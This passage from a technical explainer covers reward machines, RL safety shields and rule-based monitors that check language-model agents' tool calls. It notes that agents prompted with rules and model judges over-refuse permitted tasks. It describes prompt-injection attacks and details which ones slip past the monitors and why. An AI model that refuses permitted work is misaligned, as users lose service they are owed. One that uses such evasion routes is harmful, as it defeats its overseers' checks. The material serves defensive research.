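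They prove that the exact version almost surely converges to an optimal policy if each episode lasts at least 2^(n+1)(m+1) − 1 steps, where n is the number of states of the environment and m the number of states of the true machine. For the 108 cells of the office and a four-state machine, this is more than 10³³ steps. In practice, they used episodes of 1,000 steps in the office and the quicker method, which has no such guarantee. The robot learned optimal policies for four tasks within 150,000 training steps, while two baselines without a reward machine were still at about 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000.

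Later methods need different evidence. Parac and colleagues learn from whether each episode succeeded, failed or was incomplete, and allow for noisy labels. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers the machine from an expert's behaviour. All these methods learn the machine's states and transitions, while people supply the predicates and the labelling function. People have a reason to keep the list of predicates short because, according to *FORM* (2025), learning a machine quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states or predicates grows.

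A fixed vocabulary also limits which rewards the algorithm can model. If a person in the office deducted a point whenever the robot scattered papers, two episodes could have identical labels but different rewards. No reward machine over {coffee, office, decoration} would fit both episodes, no matter how many states it had.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also learn the labelling function. They assume access to an expert's policy and the states it passes through, but not to labels or rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. For example, a robot in a corridor might head for the office after one history and for the coffee machine after another. A solver then looks for a labelling function and a reward machine that separate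 all such pairs of histories.

This method is an exception to the rule that people choose the vocabulary, though so far only in grid worlds. The learned labels are numbers, and several solutions can explain the same behaviour equally well, so somebody still has to work out what label 3 means. The method also depends on the expert's behaviour changing with what happened earlier. If the expert always walks around the papers, this stage of the search doesn't require a label for them.

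### What the reward cannot distinguish

A simple reward machine computes every reward from the labels so far. The trace λ therefore determines the whole sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, …, and with it the return

G(λ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If P_π(λ) is the probability that policy π produces the trace λ, the expected return of the policy is

J(π) = Σ_λ P_π(λ) G(λ).

This formula depends on the policy only through the probabilities of its traces, so two policies with the same distribution of traces have the same expected return, even if they do very different things to the world.

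Suppose a second route from the coffee machine to the office is just as long as the first but avoids the doorway with the papers. A policy that takes it produces the trace { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}, the same as the policy that scatters the papers, and both earn 0.729. The three learning methods have no basis for preferring either policy, because each calculates its extra rewards or experiences from the same labels. Which route the robot learns may depend on random choices it made early in training.

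The result doesn't cover every system that uses a reward machine. The general kind of reward machine can use s, a and s′ directly, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues add the machine's reward to one that the environment already provides. Either approach could penalize disturbing paper, but only if a designer had thought of it. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may fail to penalize some undesirable change and that reward machines in general do not solve this problem.

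### Teaching and judging

A reward machine and a monitor can have the same states and transitions. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes how to turn formulas in a quantitative version of LTLf into monitors that output rewards. A reward is useful if it leads training towards a good policy, whereas a monitor's verdict should be correct about the run it checks.

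The shaped rewards for the office are a good training signal but would be a poor way to judge the agent's behaviour. The agent receives a reward of 1 for breaking a vase while carrying coffee, ten times the reward for an ordinary step.

Training also maximizes average return, so a policy can accept some failures in exchange for speed. Suppose the four-move route passes close to a vase, and the robot slips and breaks it on one trip in twenty, while a six-move route is safe. The short route has an expected return of 0.95 × 0.729 ≈ 0.69 and the safe one 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the optimal policy takes the short route even though the reward machine is working as designed. A monitor for G ¬decoration would report every broken vase as a violation, regardless of the other trips.

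High reward in training doesn't prove that the agent has learned the task, either. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) studies agents that must steer a finite-state machine whose state they can't observe. It measures separately whether an agent earns the reward and whether its neural network represents the machine's state, because an agent can do well in training through a shortcut that fails when the workflow becomes longer or noisier. If the policy receives the machine's state as an input, as it does in the product, the agent doesn't need to infer it, but it can still pick up other habits that work only in training.

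Once training is over, the rewards no longer affect what the robot does, but a monitor can catch some of the policy's remaining mistakes. The monitor helps most if its vocabulary differs from the one used in training. If its only predicates are coffee, office and decoration, it will accept the run with the scattered papers, to which the reward machine also gives full reward.

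## Shields that block unsafe actions

A *shield* is a program that prevents a violation, such as a broken vase, instead of reporting it. It uses a specification and a model of how the environment can respond to each action to predict which actions might lead to a violation. It blocks or replaces any action after which a violation could become unavoidable, and the agent is free to choose among the rest.

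Computer scientists first built shields to protect ordinary reactive programs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to agents that learn. The method requires people to supply a safety specification, such as G ¬decoration, and an *abstraction* of the environment, which is a finite model of the labels that can follow each action. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification, but it must otherwise include everything that can happen. It may also include events that never happen.

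### The safety game

The map below shows a small part of an office.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coffee machine | ramp | ramp | vase |
| B | floor | wall | office | wall |
| C | floor | papers | floor | wall |
| D | floor | floor | floor | wall |

The robot has just picked up coffee at A1 and must take it to the office at B3. The ramp is slippery and slopes down towards the vase. When the robot tries to move on the ramp, it either goes where it chose or slips and slides one cell to the right. Everywhere else its moves succeed, and driving into a wall leaves it where it was.

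The predicate "decoration" becomes true only when the vase breaks, which is too late for the shield to prevent it. The shield therefore also needs predicates for the robot's location, one for each open cell. The vocabulary still has no predicate for the papers at C2.

The algorithm models a game between the agent and an environment player. At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment player chooses any outcome that the abstraction allows. On the ramp, the environment player chooses whether the wheels slip. The agent wins if it never violates the specification, and the algorithm assumes that the environment player is trying to make it lose. In general, a position in the game consists of a state of the specification's automaton and a state of the abstraction. The automaton for G ¬decoration has only one state apart from its error state, so here the robot's cell is enough to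 identify the position.

Let Post(s, a) be the set of positions that can follow action a at position s. The standard algorithm, which Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, starts with the set W₀ of all positions that do not violate the specification. It then computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ}

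until the set stops shrinking. In the office, this takes only a few steps:

1. W₀ contains every open cell except A4, which makes eleven.
2. At A3 the wheels may slip whatever the robot tries to do, and then it hits the vase. No action is sure to keep it in W₀, so A3 drops out.
3. At A2 a slip takes the robot to A3, which is no longer in the set, so A2 drops out too.
4. At A1, "right" leads to A2 but "down" leads to B1, so A1 stays. Every other remaining cell also has a safe move, and the algorithm stops with nine cells.

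These nine cells are the *winning region* W, the positions from which the agent can obey the specification forever. At each cell, the shield allows exactly the actions with Post(s, a) ⊆ W. It blocks two moves, "right" at A1 and "up" at the office. It blocks the move at A1 three moves before the vase could break, because from A2 the robot can no longer guarantee that it will avoid the vase.

The shield prevents violations because the robot starts in W, every allowed action keeps it in W whatever the environment player does, and W contains no violations. The shield also blocks no more than necessary, since after any blocked action the environment player could force a violation.

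The game gets larger when the specification depends on past events. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and the valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second when open. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The game has 602 positions because it must track both the water level and the time since the last switch. The resulting shield never opens the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow would add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds of maximum outflow would remove 3.

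### Before or after the agent chooses

A *pre-action shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. At A1 the list would be "up", "down" and "left". A *post-action shield* lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call these "preemptive" and "post-posed" shields. Others, such as Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) in *Follow the STARs*, make a different distinction, using "pre-shielding" for shielding during training and "post-shielding" for shielding at deployment.

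A post-action shield works even with a finished policy that nobody can modify, but it needs a rule for picking the replacement action. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arbitrary fixed safe action, or have the agent rank several actions and use the highest-ranked safe one. Corsi and colleagues use the safe action closest to the original. Training also requires a rule for which action gets the credit. If the robot proposes "right" and the shield substitutes "down", the learning algorithm can punish "right", or it can give "right" the reward that "down" earned. The robot may never learn to avoid the ramp with the second method, and the first doesn't guarantee that it will. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training.

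Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields with a deep Q-learning agent in a two-player version of the game Snake. Shields improved performance during learning in every case. But in most experiments, the final policies of shielded agents were less safe without the shield than those of agents that had trained without one. This happened even when the agent received a negative reward for each blocked action. The reason may be that an agent that has never crashed has learned little about how to avoid crashing.

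The original 2017 experiments were small. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds in 2 and 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer, and for the water tank in less than a second. In a driving simulation, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in most tests. The exception was the Atari game Seaquest, where the shield prevented every violation but did not affect learning.

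### Accepting a little risk

The exact shield rules out the ramp no matter how rarely the wheels slip. A *probabilistic shield* needs a model with probabilities and blocks an action only if the action's risk is too high. The risk σ(s, a) is usually the probability of a violation within the next n steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible.

Suppose the wheels slip on one attempt in twenty. If the robot goes right from A1, its safest next move is to turn back. It then breaks the vase only if it slips at A2 while turning back and slips again at A3, so the risk is 0.05² = 0.25%. Going right again at A2 has a risk of 5%, as does the safest action at A3.

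An *absolute* threshold allows an action if σ(s, a) ≤ λ. With λ = 1%, the robot may drive onto the ramp but must then try to turn back. If it slips to A3, the shield blocks every action and the robot is stuck. With a horizon of n = 2, the shield would calculate the risk of going right from A1 as zero, because the vase cannot break before the third move.

A *relative* threshold compares each action with the safest one available, so it always allows at least one action. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of threshold. It builds on earlier shields that computed the risk of every action in every state in advance, but its shield calculates the risks while the agent is on its way to its next decision, for example while a robot is driving down a corridor.

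This convenience weakens the guarantee, because the safest action may still be very dangerous. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a bound for absolute thresholds. If the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of a violation within n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

If the shield allows each action a risk of up to λ = 1%, the total risk over 100 steps can be as high as 63%. The actual risk may be much lower, but a threshold that sounds strict for one action can permit a lot of risk over a whole run.

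### Shields that change during a run

Most shields enforce one specification, and each new specification requires solving a new game. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have tried to make shields more flexible.

Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. If each of 400 grid cells might contain an obstacle, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible specifications, far too many to prepare for separately. They compute one shield per cell in advance and combine the relevant ones during the run, allowing only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave the robot with no allowed action, for example if one obstacle's shield allows only "up" at some position and another's allows only "down". The algorithm removes such positions, along with any from which the robot could no longer be sure of avoiding them.

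The robot can see only its surroundings, so the shield treats everything beyond them as an obstacle. The robot switches to a new shield only when its position is in that shield's winning region, and otherwise keeps using the old one. In 70 simulated problems, preparing the shields took minutes and updating them took up to a few seconds per step, as little as a fifth of the time needed to rebuild them from scratch. The robot sometimes got stuck. The proof requires that obstacles stay still, and the method can handle new combinations of hazards only if the hazards themselves were listed in advance. Adding a new predicate would mean rebuilding the shield.

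A shield for G ¬decoration would let the robot drive into the wall at A1 forever, because this never violates the formula. Anand and colleagues address this weakness with shields called STARs, which can also enforce liveness properties, such as visiting a charging station again and again. STARs raise the probabilities of actions that make progress, by an amount that an operator can adjust during the run. The operator might choose a low setting while the battery is full, so that the robot concentrates on its task, and a high one when the battery is nearly empty. STARs can also adapt to new goals and failed actuators, but they still need a model of which states can follow which.

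### What the guarantee assumes

People sometimes describe a shielded agent as "provably safe". Written out for an exact shield, the argument is as follows:

1. The labels that the shield receives are right.
2. The abstraction covers everything the real environment can do.
3. The specification names every harm.
4. Therefore, an agent that starts in the winning region and acts only through the shield does no harm.

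Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the labels and the abstraction are correct, the trace satisfies the specification. That ensures "no harm" only if the specification is also complete, which their proof does not cover.

Even a perfect shield can fail if its labels are wrong. If the robot is at A1 but its vision system locates it at B1, where moving right would only bump it into a wall, the shield will allow "right" and the robot will drive onto the ramp. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues reduce this risk by having the vision system output a set of possible locations, large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The shield then allows only actions that are safe at every location in the set. For the set {A1, B1}, it would block "right".

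*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measures how often a cautious shield fails to keep an agent safe and how often it leaves the agent stuck. The shield uses labelled data to estimate a range for each of the vision system's error rates, and it tracks every belief about the true state that is consistent with what the agent has seen and done. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under all these beliefs. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing for 20 steps, the aircraft left its safe bounds in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%, compared with 35.5% and 15.5% for a simpler shield that used a single estimate of each error rate. In a grid world where 50 states produced only three different observations, the new shield cut failures from 16% to 6%, but 80% of runs got stuck. Where observations almost identified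 the state, every shield tested could keep the agent safe in roughly 97% to 99% of runs.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. Over H steps, the shield ensures safety with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the probability that a safe action keeps the agent in the safe set. Even if γ = 1, the bound for the 20 steps of taxiing is only 36% at β = 0.95, the strictest setting tested.

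The abstraction can fail even when every label is correct. Suppose someone waxes the floor at A1, so that the robot can slip onto the ramp. The shield will still allow "down" at A1, because in its abstraction that move always leads to B1. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, since the shield has to work only in environments that match the model. The guarantee therefore no longer holds once the robot slips.

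*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects when the environment doesn't match the shield's abstraction and repairs the specification. In one test, a controller must pump water out of a mine when the level is high, but must not pump when methane is present, because it could cause an explosion. The abstraction assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When the researchers broke this assumption after training, an ordinary shield went from complete success to complete failure, while the adaptive shield succeeded in both conditions. They got a similar result in Seaquest by making the submarine's oxygen run out faster than the model predicted.

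Georgescu and colleagues measured these successes against the repaired specification, not the original. In the mine, the repair removed the requirement to pump while methane is present. This is a sensible choice between two dangers, but it leaves the mine with less protection against flooding than its designers asked for. The repaired shield also relies on a new assumption that the methane will keep clearing for long enough to pump the water out. The system can detect a mismatch only if it shows up in the labels, and that may happen too late. When the robot slips at A1, for example, its location reveals the error only once it is on the ramp.

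It is harder to test whether a specification is complete, because a shield can perfectly enforce an incomplete one. In Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues used a shield to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and to stop it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. Neither rule covers the objects that the submarine must avoid or destroy, so it could collide with them any number of times without a reported violation.

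### From the vase to the papers

A shield can also make a harm more likely if none of its predicates covers that harm. The robot can take three routes from the coffee machine to the office. The table gives the expected return of each route, assuming a reward of 1 for a delivery, a discount factor of 0.9 and wheels that slip one time in twenty.

| Route | Moves | Expected return | Breaks the vase | Scatters the papers |
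|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down the ramp | 3 | 0.95 × 0.9² ≈ 0.77 | One trip in 20 | Never |
| Through C2 | 5 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | Never | Every trip |
| Along row D | 7 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 | Never | Never |

Without a shield, the best policy takes the ramp, where it occasionally breaks a vase but never touches the papers. The exact shield blocks the ramp, and the best remaining policy goes through C2, scattering the papers whenever someone has restacked them. The robot could avoid both harms by taking row D, but neither its reward nor the shield gives it any reason to make the two extra moves.

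The shield has worked by every measure that uses the labels. Violations have fallen from one trip in twenty to none. But the labels record that the robot crossed C2, not whether anything was lying there.

Shields don't always have this effect. If the papers had been on the ramp, the shield would have protected them by accident. But an agent blocked from some actions takes others, and it chooses among those by reward. A post-action shield can also cause the harm directly, because the usual methods of picking a replacement action don't factor in the papers. The guarantee that a shield interferes as little as possible doesn't prevent this either, since it covers only how many actions the shield blocks, not what the agent does instead.

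If somebody noticed the problem and added a predicate for scattered papers, the same algorithm could solve it. C2 would no longer be in the winning region, the shield would block the three moves that lead there, and the robot would take row D. An allowlist, which permits only what people have approved, might have protected the papers without anyone thinking of them, but it would also block many harmless actions.

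## Rule-based monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on the world through *tool calls*. The model writes a structured request, such as a refund of $50 for a particular order, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. Nothing outside the conversation changes until that software runs, so a monitor that checks each request first can prevent harm. The request has named fields, which are much easier to turn into labels than a camera image.

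A monitor placed here resembles a post-action shield, but it usually has no model of the environment to predict harm several steps ahead. It can use only the proposed call and the record of the run so far.

### What a monitor can check at a tool call

ContrAgent, the system that reminds agents about unsent confirmations, uses a fixed set of about twenty kinds of predicate. Xiao and colleagues designed each kind so that a short program can evaluate it without calling a model. The table gives the main kinds, with examples for a refund agent.

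| Question | Predicate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool? | Call(T) | The agent is calling the refund tool |
| Which arguments? | ArgHas(T, f, p), or Num(T, f) compared with a number | The amount is at most $42 |
| How many? | Cnt(T) compared with a number | The agent has made at most two transfers |
| Whose permission? | Perm(Q) | The caller has permission to approve refunds |
| What came back? | OutHas(T, p) | The result of the policy check contains "approved" |

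LTLf formulas express order, so order needs no separate predicate. Each agent action takes one position in the trace, and the tool's result goes in the same position when it arrives. "Next" therefore means the agent's next action, not the tool's reply. The monitor keeps counts outside the automaton and passes in only the answer to a comparison, such as whether the agent has made more than two transfers. This lets a finite automaton enforce a limit on a running total.

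Xiao and colleagues show why the history matters with four short runs in which every call would be acceptable by itself. A guard that checks one call at a time misses the violation in all four. In one run, the agent makes a third transfer when the rules allow two. In another, it edits a file after a money-laundering check that should have frozen the file.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates to check, and a response to enforce. Their first example protects a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob:

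- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user to inspect the transfer.

AgentSpec can apply rules before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. For example, a rule can let a money transfer proceed if the recipient, Bob, is the user's son, but require the user's approval if the agent has picked a new colleague with the same name. Rules can also stop the agent, run an action chosen in advance, or have the model reconsider its plan.

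The rule is only three lines long because most of the logic is in the predicate, a Python function that someone has to write to determine who counts as family.

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 25 categories of risky request. In two categories, none of the agent's programs contained the requested flaw. In the other 23, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, and 22 of the 31 misses were in the side-channel vulnerability category. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because those were harmless.

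The rules stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any hazardous task in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. A simulated car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck. Checking the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole robot or coding task.

OpenAI's o1, now an old model, also wrote a set of rules. These caught 87% of the risky code but tended to cover only what was in the examples o1 had been given. One rule protected only the configuration files named in the examples and missed similar files. Another, based on a guideline against pouring liquids where they do damage, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

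### Agent-C

AgentSpec rules are easiest to write about the current action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules relate tool calls to one another. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls in order. *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call.

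One of their rules applies to a shop's customer-service agent. Before the agent looks up an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and that customer must own the order.

Suppose a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a camera and gives her order number, and the agent immediately proposes a call to fetch the order's details. Agent-C adds the call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into logic, and gives the result to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold together. The solver finds no continuation of the trace that would satisfy the rules, because the identity check must come before the fetch and no later call can change that order. Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. If the agent first looks up Sofia's email and finds the owner of the order, the same call will pass.

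With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard only the rejected call and resume generation from that point. With a model accessed through a company's API, it has to send the whole prompt again. In either case, the call goes ahead only if the solver finds the constraints satisfiable, so a solver timeout also blocks the call.

Under the earlier refund rule, a confirmation to one customer also counted for a refund to another. Variables such as the order number fix this by letting an *After* rule require both calls to name the same customer. Two refunds to that customer could still share one confirmation unless the rule also matches refund numbers.

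Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules so far, it will still satisfy them after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof does not guarantee that the agent will do everything the rules still require. If the agent tries to finish while a required call is outstanding, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but it does not make the call itself.

On 115 retail tasks, an agent using the open model Qwen3-32B followed the policy 38% of the time without a guard, 84% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The theorem predicts the 100%, so the share of tasks completed within the policy is more informative. That share was 26% without a guard, 37% with AgentSpec and 53% with Agent-C. On 50 airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, with 39% against 36%. Across both sets, tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a guard.

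Kamath and colleagues extended the vocabulary to cover consent. The shop's policy requires the customer's explicit consent to some actions, but customers give it in the conversation, and no tool call recorded it. The researchers therefore added a tool just to record that the customer has agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so the record is only as reliable as the agent's understanding of the conversation.

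### ContrAgent and the $50 refund

Each rule in ContrAgent is a *contract* with two parts. The *assumption* is a formula about the agent's environment, for example that the policy service supplies valid authorization. The *guarantee* is a formula about what the agent must do if the assumption holds. Each formula has its own automaton, and both automata advance at every step.

Xiao and colleagues give an example in which the assumption is simply "true". The guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits a refund to $42. It can be written as

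(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → within_limit),

where "within_limit" is true if the amount in the current call is at most 42. The table follows an agent that gets the approval and then proposes a refund of $50.

| Proposed action | Label | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get approval | {approval} | G(refund → within_limit) | Allowed |
| Refund $50 | {refund} | false | Blocked |
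| Refund $42 | {refund, within_limit} | G(refund → within_limit) | Allowed |

The second call would permanently violate the guarantee, so the monitor blocks it before any money moves. It removes the call from the trace and sends the agent the contract's name and a short explanation. The agent can then propose a smaller refund, as in the last row.

The formula has some consequences its writer may not want. Two refunds of $25 would both pass, because "within_limit" applies to each call separately. The first approval also covers every later refund in the session. A session with no refund request fails if it contains no approval, because "until" requires the approval to happen. The vocabulary can express fixes for all of these problems, but someone has to notice the problems first.

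When the assumption is not trivial, the two automata help an operator find the cause of a failure. If the assumption is permanently violated, ContrAgent marks the contract as "idle", and the operator should look at the policy service. If the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption isn't, ContrAgent marks the contract as "fail", and the fault lies with the agent. The monitor blocks the event in both cases.

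### How well ContrAgent works

Xiao and Liu work for Sponsio Labs, which makes the monitoring software that ContrAgent grew out of, so two of the three authors have a commercial interest in the results. The third, Nuzzo, is at the University of California, Berkeley.

Their main live test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written operating procedures. They ran 40 tasks in each of seven domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out. They compared ContrAgent with an agent that had no procedure, an agent with the procedure in its prompt, and an agent with a second language model judging its calls against the procedure. Each cell gives success and then safety, in percent.

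| Domain | No procedure | ContrAgent | Procedure in prompt | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 70 / 65 | 70 / 100 | 58 / 100 | 42 / 100 |
| Vehicle licensing | 100 / 60 | 100 / 100 | 72 / 98 | 20 / 100 |
| Healthcare | 90 / 48 | 83 / 100 | 52 / 95 | 20 / 100 |
| Hotel | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 30 / 98 | 15 / 100 |
| Library | 80 / 25 | 80 / 100 | 48 / 95 | 22 / 98 |
| University | 100 / 8 | 100 / 83 | 92 / 82 | 33 / 88 |
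| Online market | 100 / 20 | 100 / 100 | 92 / 90 | 15 / 98 |
| Mean | 91 / 32 | 90 / 98 | 64 / 94 | 24 / 98 |
| Extra time per task | – | 0.135 s | 0.905 s | 1.34 s |

ContrAgent raised safety from 32% to 98%, while success fell only from 91% to 90%. The 32% is low partly because the unguarded agent had not been told the rules. Putting them in the prompt raised safety to 94%, but the agent then refused many things it was allowed to do. The judge was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most permitted tasks.

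ContrAgent's advantage over prompting grew with the length of the procedure. On permitted tasks, the prompted agent's success rate was 87% with one or two constraints but 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent's success rate stayed at 77% or above throughout. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%, although its success rate dropped to 68%.

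These are strong results for enforcement, but they show less about how hard the rules are to write. Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the benchmark's own structured procedures, whereas a company would usually have to start from a policy manual.

A second SOPBench test was less favourable. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 23 models, including 5,435 runs in which an agent had done something forbidden. The contracts caught 75% of these. Correcting every error in the most influential predicate, which records whether the agent's main action succeeded, raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the sensors worked and that the contracts didn't cover the remaining quarter. The contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

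ContrAgent can also grade finished runs, but the score depends heavily on the choice of rules. A count of violations gives a breach of etiquette the same weight as an unauthorized refund unless someone decides otherwise. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task on all four attempts without breaking a rule. The main reason was that it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the rules banned, in nearly every successful run. When Xiao and colleagues dropped that rule, the scores rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

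### The attacks it missed

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a search result. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded injections from the AgentDojo benchmark. Their contracts treated any value that first appeared in a tool's output as untrusted. The contracts blocked a call with outside effects, such as sending money, if its target was untrusted and not among the task's legitimate targets.

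Across 22 models, this cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The legitimate targets in the contracts came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a monitor in ordinary use would not have. A version with rules learned from the attacks cut the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on the same attacks, so this result is not evidence of how well it would work on new ones.

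Xiao and colleagues also examined the attacks that got through. In 82% of them, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it give the attacker's answer in its reply. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call with legitimate values. In the refund example, this could be a $40 refund to the customer's own account when the shop owed nothing. The amount, the account and the order of the calls would all satisfy the contract.

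Better sensors for the existing predicates would not have caught either group. The first lies outside the tool calls that the contracts check, and the second differs from honest behaviour only in the reason for the call.

### Fixed rules and model judges

The main alternative is a *model judge*, a language model that reads the policy along with the agent's actions and decides whether they comply. Judges take more time and compute. ContrAgent took a median of 0.1 milliseconds to check each SOPBench call against several dozen contracts. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 600 milliseconds and 196 generated tokens per call for a guard model that is faster than its rivals. Because agents are themselves slow, this was only 7% of total task time.

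A rule-based monitor can still be slow if it needs a language model to apply its rules. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), AgentSpec added practically no time, and small guard models added less than a second per episode. Two systems that used a language model to interpret rules or reason about them added 8 and 23 seconds. Using the model in advance to write the rules can reduce the number of calls. On the airline tasks in *NOMOS* (2026), one system used 40 model calls to turn a written policy into rules, which cost about a dollar with a frontier model, and made no calls while the agent was working. A language-model judge needed 347 calls on the same tasks, and task success did not differ significantly between the two.

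Fixed rules also always give the same trace the same verdict, which matters to an auditor or to a customer who wants to know why the agent refused a refund. In the live SOPBench trials, ContrAgent's results varied by at most 0.4 percentage points within a domain, compared with 2 to 4 points for methods that relied on a model's judgement.

It is less clear which approach makes better decisions. The judge in the SOPBench test was extremely cautious, but other judges are not. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares a permission gate based on an editable tree of policies with a separate model judge. Neither let any attack reach its full goal. The agent completed 57 of 64 normal tasks with the judge and 51 with the gate, but the gate was more than three times as fast. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the rule-based gates it tested on τ²-bench.

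What a guard tells an agent after refusing an action can matter as much as the refusal itself. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guard whose policy is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Agents completed 72.7% of τ²-bench tasks without the guard and 68.9% when it refused actions without explanation, a significant drop. When the guard explained its refusals, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the unguarded result.

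*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) made a more controlled comparison by giving the same structured facts about tools and tasks to a set of logical rules, a conventional scoring program and a language model. With complete instructions, all three classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Removing the rules about combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then using the network, made the results much worse. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank the methods, but the experiment suggests that good facts and complete rules matter more than whether a program or a model applies them.

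Judges can cover more cases than fixed rules because they can consider what a message means. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, ContrAgent had an F1 score of 92%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unsafe records caught. But Xiao and colleagues found that the records ContrAgent missed depended on meaning rather than procedure, and a judge with a memory of earlier cases scored higher. Some tool calls are also hard for fixed rules to interpret. LEANGUARD puts tools whose effects it can't determine, such as shell commands, in a separate category, since a one-line command can do almost anything to a computer.

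### A common format for policies

Companies have mostly built these checks separately for each agent, in prompts, application code or framework-specific hooks. Microsoft has published an open specification, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), so that a security team can write a policy once and use it with different frameworks. ACS is still in beta and is one company's proposal, although CrewAI, which makes another agent framework, supports it.

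ACS defines eight points at which software can check an agent: at startup, on the user's input, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, on the final output, and at shutdown. At each point, the program running the agent supplies a snapshot of the situation in a standard format. A policy engine then evaluates the rules and returns a verdict of "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate". In Microsoft's example, a rule denies any email to a recipient outside the company, and Python and Node programs get the same verdict from the same policy file.

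The format supports both rules and judges. A classifier or language model can first examine a message and attach its finding to the snapshot, and a fixed rule can then use that finding as another input. This lets the rules check more, but any mistake by the model enters the trace as a labelling error.

ACS does not keep its own record of the run and checks each snapshot separately, so a rule about the order of events works only if the snapshot includes the earlier ones. For example, if the program leaves the approval of a refund out of the snapshot, the policy engine can't distinguish that refund from an unapproved one.

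### Predicates from a model's internal activations

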